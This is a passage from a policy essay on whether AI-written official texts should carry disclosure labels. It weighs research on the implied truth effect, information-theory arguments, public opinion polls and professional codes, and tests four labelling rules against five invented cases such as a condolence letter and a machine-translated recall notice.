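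Partial labelling also made unlabelled images seem more authentic in *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*. In an experiment cited in *Unspectacular Feed*, labels made people more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures, which is closer to the harm that critics fear. Explaining the labelling may not help much. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the implied truth effect persists even when researchers tell participants how the labels work.

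The evidence for text is weaker. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect with AI labels on headlines and did not find one. If it does occur with official text, the EU's exemption would have an odd result at the ministry with 300 AI drafts, where staff checked 240 properly and a manager skimmed 60. Readers who see labels elsewhere might assume that people wrote all 300. They would be wrong about who wrote them, but only the 60 skimmed drafts would mislead them about reliability.

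Readers can also wrongly suspect that unlabelled content is AI-made. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people believed that even the real photograph was AI-made. Believing that an image was AI-made lowered opinions of the outlet's quality and demand for its newsletter by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was real. Careful human writers already face the same problem with readers who suspect that every smooth paragraph is AI-written.

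One remedy is to label human work as well. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that adding "verified" labels to some headlines in an earlier experiment removed the implied truth effect. A ministry could print "written by staff without AI" where that was true. Every office would want that label, so someone would have to check that it was accurate.

### Readers learn nothing from a label that is everywhere

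If AI helps with nearly every official text, a rule that covers all AI use will put a label on nearly every text. The loss of information is measurable. In information theory, an event with probability *q* conveys −log₂ *q* bits, where the result of a fair coin toss is one bit. For a reader who knows roughly how common AI labels are, the figures are:

| Share of texts with a label | Information from seeing a label | Information from seeing none |
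|---|---|---|
| 6%, about the share of US government web pages with AI text in August 2026 | 4.1 bits | 0.1 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.2 bits | 3.3 bits |

If 90% of an institution's notices contain AI text, an AI label is nearly worthless, but its absence is informative. The institution would do better to mark the few notices that people wrote unaided, which is another argument for a human label. This problem affects only yes-or-no labels. A more specific label, such as "a model translated this and nobody has checked it", is still useful on the few notices where it applies.

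Readers may stop looking at disclosures long before saturation. In *Want governments to trust AI?*, the newsletter writer fermonge predicts that Europeans will ignore the EU's icon as they ignore cookie notices. fermonge gives no data, but the prediction is reasonable because some participants in Prajod and colleagues' experiment overlooked notices they had been told to read.

An agency that labelled all its output might lose less trust per text than one that labelled a third of it, although its readers would also learn less. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read the same Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, but were told different things about who wrote them. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

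### Breaches are hard to prove

Nobody can enforce a labelling duty without knowing which texts AI wrote. AI detectors do badly on short, edited and formulaic text, and they cannot show whether a competent person reviewed a draft. When an official pastes a paragraph from a chatbot into a letter, no one else sees it happen.

A disclosure duty can still be useful when violations are rarely detected, because many organisations follow rules that are clear and easy to follow. "Label every letter that the office's drafting tool wrote" is such a rule, and the tool could add the notice itself. "Label every text that nobody has properly reviewed" is much less clear, so offices can break it while believing they comply. A duty to keep drafts is the easiest to enforce, since an inspector can name ten letters and ask for the drafts.

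### Accuracy is what matters

According to fermonge, people mostly care whether content is accurate, whatever tool produced it, so regulators should require proof of accuracy where it matters. Governments buying AI systems could write accuracy targets, liability for harmful errors and a guaranteed route to a human into their contracts. The EU already accepts accountability in place of disclosure, fermonge adds, by exempting text for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

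The argument that accuracy matters more than disclosure is largely right for a recall notice or an unemployment figure. A correct river level helps a family more than a disclosure icon does. But the family can't tell whether the level is correct, so somebody else has to check it for them. A supplier's contract gives the ministry, not the reader, a claim against the supplier. It would not cover a caseworker who used a general chatbot, and a supplier that met a 99% target on two million letters could still send 20,000 wrong ones. Of the three proposed terms, the route to a human would help a claimant most. Accuracy also does little for a condolence letter, which can be true in every statement and still be worthless to the family.

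A related worry is that labels will discourage uses of AI that help the public. The trade body PRCA (2026) quotes the senior English judge Sir Geoffrey Vos asking whether professionals can show reasonable care if they refuse AI that is "better, quicker and cheaper". Spanish-speaking residents would be worse off if weather offices stopped translating warnings to avoid printing a notice. But the NWS attaches a disclaimer to its automatic translations, and the programme has grown.

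### Do governments owe more than companies?

Readers have the strongest claim to facts that help them decide whether to rely on a text when the institution that wrote it has great power over them. A benefits claimant has only one benefits office and may lose money by ignoring its letters, while a customer who distrusts one airline's letters can often fly with another. Governments can also fine, deport and imprison the people they write to.

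The argument about compensation supports the same conclusion, at least in the United States. Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's wrong advice, and a government that can't be made to pay has more reason to warn people in advance. The argument that taxpayers fund the work is a weaker reason for disclosure. They can reasonably ask how departments use AI, but each department could meet that request by publishing an account of its practice, without putting a notice on every letter.

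Even fermonge, who opposes labels, thinks government should meet a higher standard of trust than any private organisation. The public may distinguish less sharply between the two, since similarly large majorities in separate polls wanted disclosure from local governments and on content in general.

The distinction between public and private also fits some cases poorly. A private water company has customers who can't leave, and a heater manufacturer's recall notice can prevent deaths, while a ministry's tourism brochure binds nobody. Institutions with more power over the reader should have a stricter duty to disclose, which usually means a stricter duty for governments.

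### What people say they want

Large majorities want disclosure in every poll on the question. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed Americans about distinguishing AI work from human work, and YouGov asked Britons about journalism. *Trust in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), a report by the media-monitoring company Meltwater, uses a YouGov survey in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Smart Cities Dive reported on a PayIt poll of people who had recently dealt with state or local government online.

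| Poll | Respondents | What they supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | US adults | Being able to tell whether AI or people made something | 76% |
| YouGov, February 2026 | 2,014 British adults | Disclosure of AI news articles with no human editor | 91% |
| YouGov, same poll | As above | Disclosure of AI news articles with human oversight | 80% |
| YouGov, same poll | As above | Disclosure when AI only proofread an article | 49% |
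| Meltwater, February to March 2026 | 9,869 adults in seven countries | Content stating that AI created it | 86% |
| Verasight, May 2026 | 1,000 US adults | Campaigns always disclosing AI-written messages | 74% |
| Smart Cities Dive, July 2026 | 815 US adults | Local governments always disclosing AI in digital services | Nearly 90% |

The polls show that people consider AI authorship relevant, but not that they would read a notice or that it would help them judge a text. Respondents give up nothing by saying yes to disclosure, and none of these questions was about an ordinary press release or official letter. The examples in the seven-country question were videos, images and sounds.

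Human oversight reduced British respondents' support for disclosure by only 11 points, so most would still want a label on the kind of reviewed text that the EU's Article 50(4) exempts. But they may have been thinking about who deserves credit for an article, which matters less for a ministry's notice.

People also care what AI is used for. PayIt found that comfort rose for nearly every use when its questions named the use instead of referring to AI in general. Respondents favoured AI handling complaints by 54% to 46%, and were almost evenly divided on AI that evaluates eligibility for benefits. In a poll on medicine, Pew Research Center's *Most Americans say it's highly important that their healthcare provider tells them* (2026) reported strong demand for disclosure. A notice that describes the use may therefore be more welcome than the icon alone.

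### Four rules applied to five texts

Most proposals come down to one of four norms: label everything AI touched, label only what nobody has reviewed, label according to the kind of text, or replace labels on individual texts with a named responsible person, an institution-wide statement and retained drafts. They give different answers on five invented but ordinary cases:

- **Unemployment release.** A model turns the month's figures into prose, and a statistician checks every sentence.
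- **Condolence letter.** A minister reads a model's letter to the parents of a drowned lifeboat volunteer, changes nothing and signs it.
- **Reply to a complaint.** A woman complains that her disability payment is late. A caseworker skims the model's reply and misses that it gives her three months to appeal, when she has one.
- **Recall notice.** An engineer writes and approves an English notice about a heater that can catch fire. A model translates it into Polish, and nobody reads the Polish.
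- **Report chapter.** Consultants have a model summarise 40 studies and correct only its style. The ministry that commissioned the report doesn't know this and publishes the chapter.

Bad answers are in italics.

| Text | Label everything | Label unreviewed text | Label by kind | Records, no item labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment release | *A label that helps nobody* | No label | No label | No label, and a statistician to ask |
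| Condolence letter | *A label that hurts the parents* | *No label, because the minister read it* | A label, or no AI at all | *No label, and a draft that may surface later* |
| Reply to a complaint | A label | *A label is due, but the caseworker thinks skimming was review* | A label and a person to contact | *No warning before the deadline* |
| Recall notice in Polish | A label | A label | *No label* | *No label* |
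| Report chapter | *A label is due, but the ministry doesn't know* | *A label is due, but the consultants think they reviewed it* | *No label* | No label, but drafts that show where errors began |

**Label everything.** Most poll respondents seem to want something close to this, and several professional codes call for it too. The *AI Guidelines* of the International Public Relations Association (IPRA), adopted in October 2023, require members to disclose AI content and have people with relevant expertise check its facts. They define AI content as anything produced with generative AI, so they may not cover a letter that AI only proofread. Global Alliance (2025) calls open disclosure essential. The Warsaw Principles of ICCO, an international association of public relations consultancies, demand clear disclosure, especially for content that looks real. PRCA Ireland (2026) prints them in its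 code of practice.

Kentucky's statute and the April version of California's AB 2412 belong here too. The committee analysis for the California bill's first hearing listed no registered supporters or opponents, so the organisations that would have had to print the notices had not yet registered a position.

The disclosure norm fails for the unemployment release because a monthly label would slightly reduce readers' belief in figures that a statistician has checked, and readers would learn to ignore labels. For the condolence letter, its one merit is that a minister who must print "AI" under the signature may decide to write the letter personally.

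**Labeling only unreviewed text** is the rule in the EU and Montana, and the REAL Act would apply it to routine federal text. The Irish public relations institute, PRII (2026), rightly stresses to its members that they must show that someone meaningfully reviewed AI material and did not simply approve it. The rule works well for the recall notice, because everybody knows that nobody read the Polish text.

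Exempting reviewed text from disclosure fails when people misjudge how carefully they have checked it. The caseworker and the consultants both believe they have reviewed the text, so the two texts with errors go out unlabelled. The exemption also wrongly covers the condolence letter, because the minister's reading counts as review but does not supply the effort that the parents would value. Article 50(4) does not cover private letters like this one anyway.

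**Label by kind of text.** The strictest requirements would apply where sincerity or an individual's rights are at stake, whoever reviewed the draft. California's rule on benefits letters comes close to this for text that affects rights. Two professional bodies lean the same way, though neither lists kinds of text. According to PRNEWS's *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025* (2025), the Public Relations Society of America advises disclosing significant AI influence, particularly where it could affect how people perceive a message or how trust develops, but disclosure may not be necessary if people have meaningfully shaped the result. PRCA wants transparency in proportion to risk and audience expectations.

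This norm works best for the condolence letter and the complaint, because in both cases the decision to disclose doesn't depend on an official's opinion of their own diligence. It doesn't cover the recall notice, which involves neither sincerity nor legal rights, although a mistranslated instruction could cause a house fire. Adding physical safety to the list would fix that. The report chapter is harder to cover, because a commissioned report can be about anything, and adding every report that might influence policy would come close to labelling everything. Someone also has to classify mixed texts, such as a compensation offer that begins with an apology.

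**Institutions could keep records and name a responsible person instead of labelling each item.** fermonge would replace labels with responsibility for accuracy, and the British government's communications policy relies mainly on human oversight. Professional bodies increasingly stress accountability, but alongside disclosure, not in place of it. PRCA wants named individuals or teams to answer for AI-driven work. When the Chartered Institute of Public Relations announced its guide in June, it promised members advice on who is accountable when something goes wrong (CIPR, 2026). PRSA's ethics chair says its updated guidance emphasises human accountability (PRSA, 2026). Global Alliance (2026) added traceability to its definition of responsible AI in November.

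Records are the only one of the four answers that helps with the report chapter, because an inquiry could compare the draft with the 40 studies and find where a false reference entered. That works only if the contract requires the consultants to keep their drafts and hand them over. Records would also show that the model, not the caseworker, invented the three-month deadline. But by the time anyone checked them, the woman might have missed the real deadline and the Polish-speaking family might have kept using the heater.
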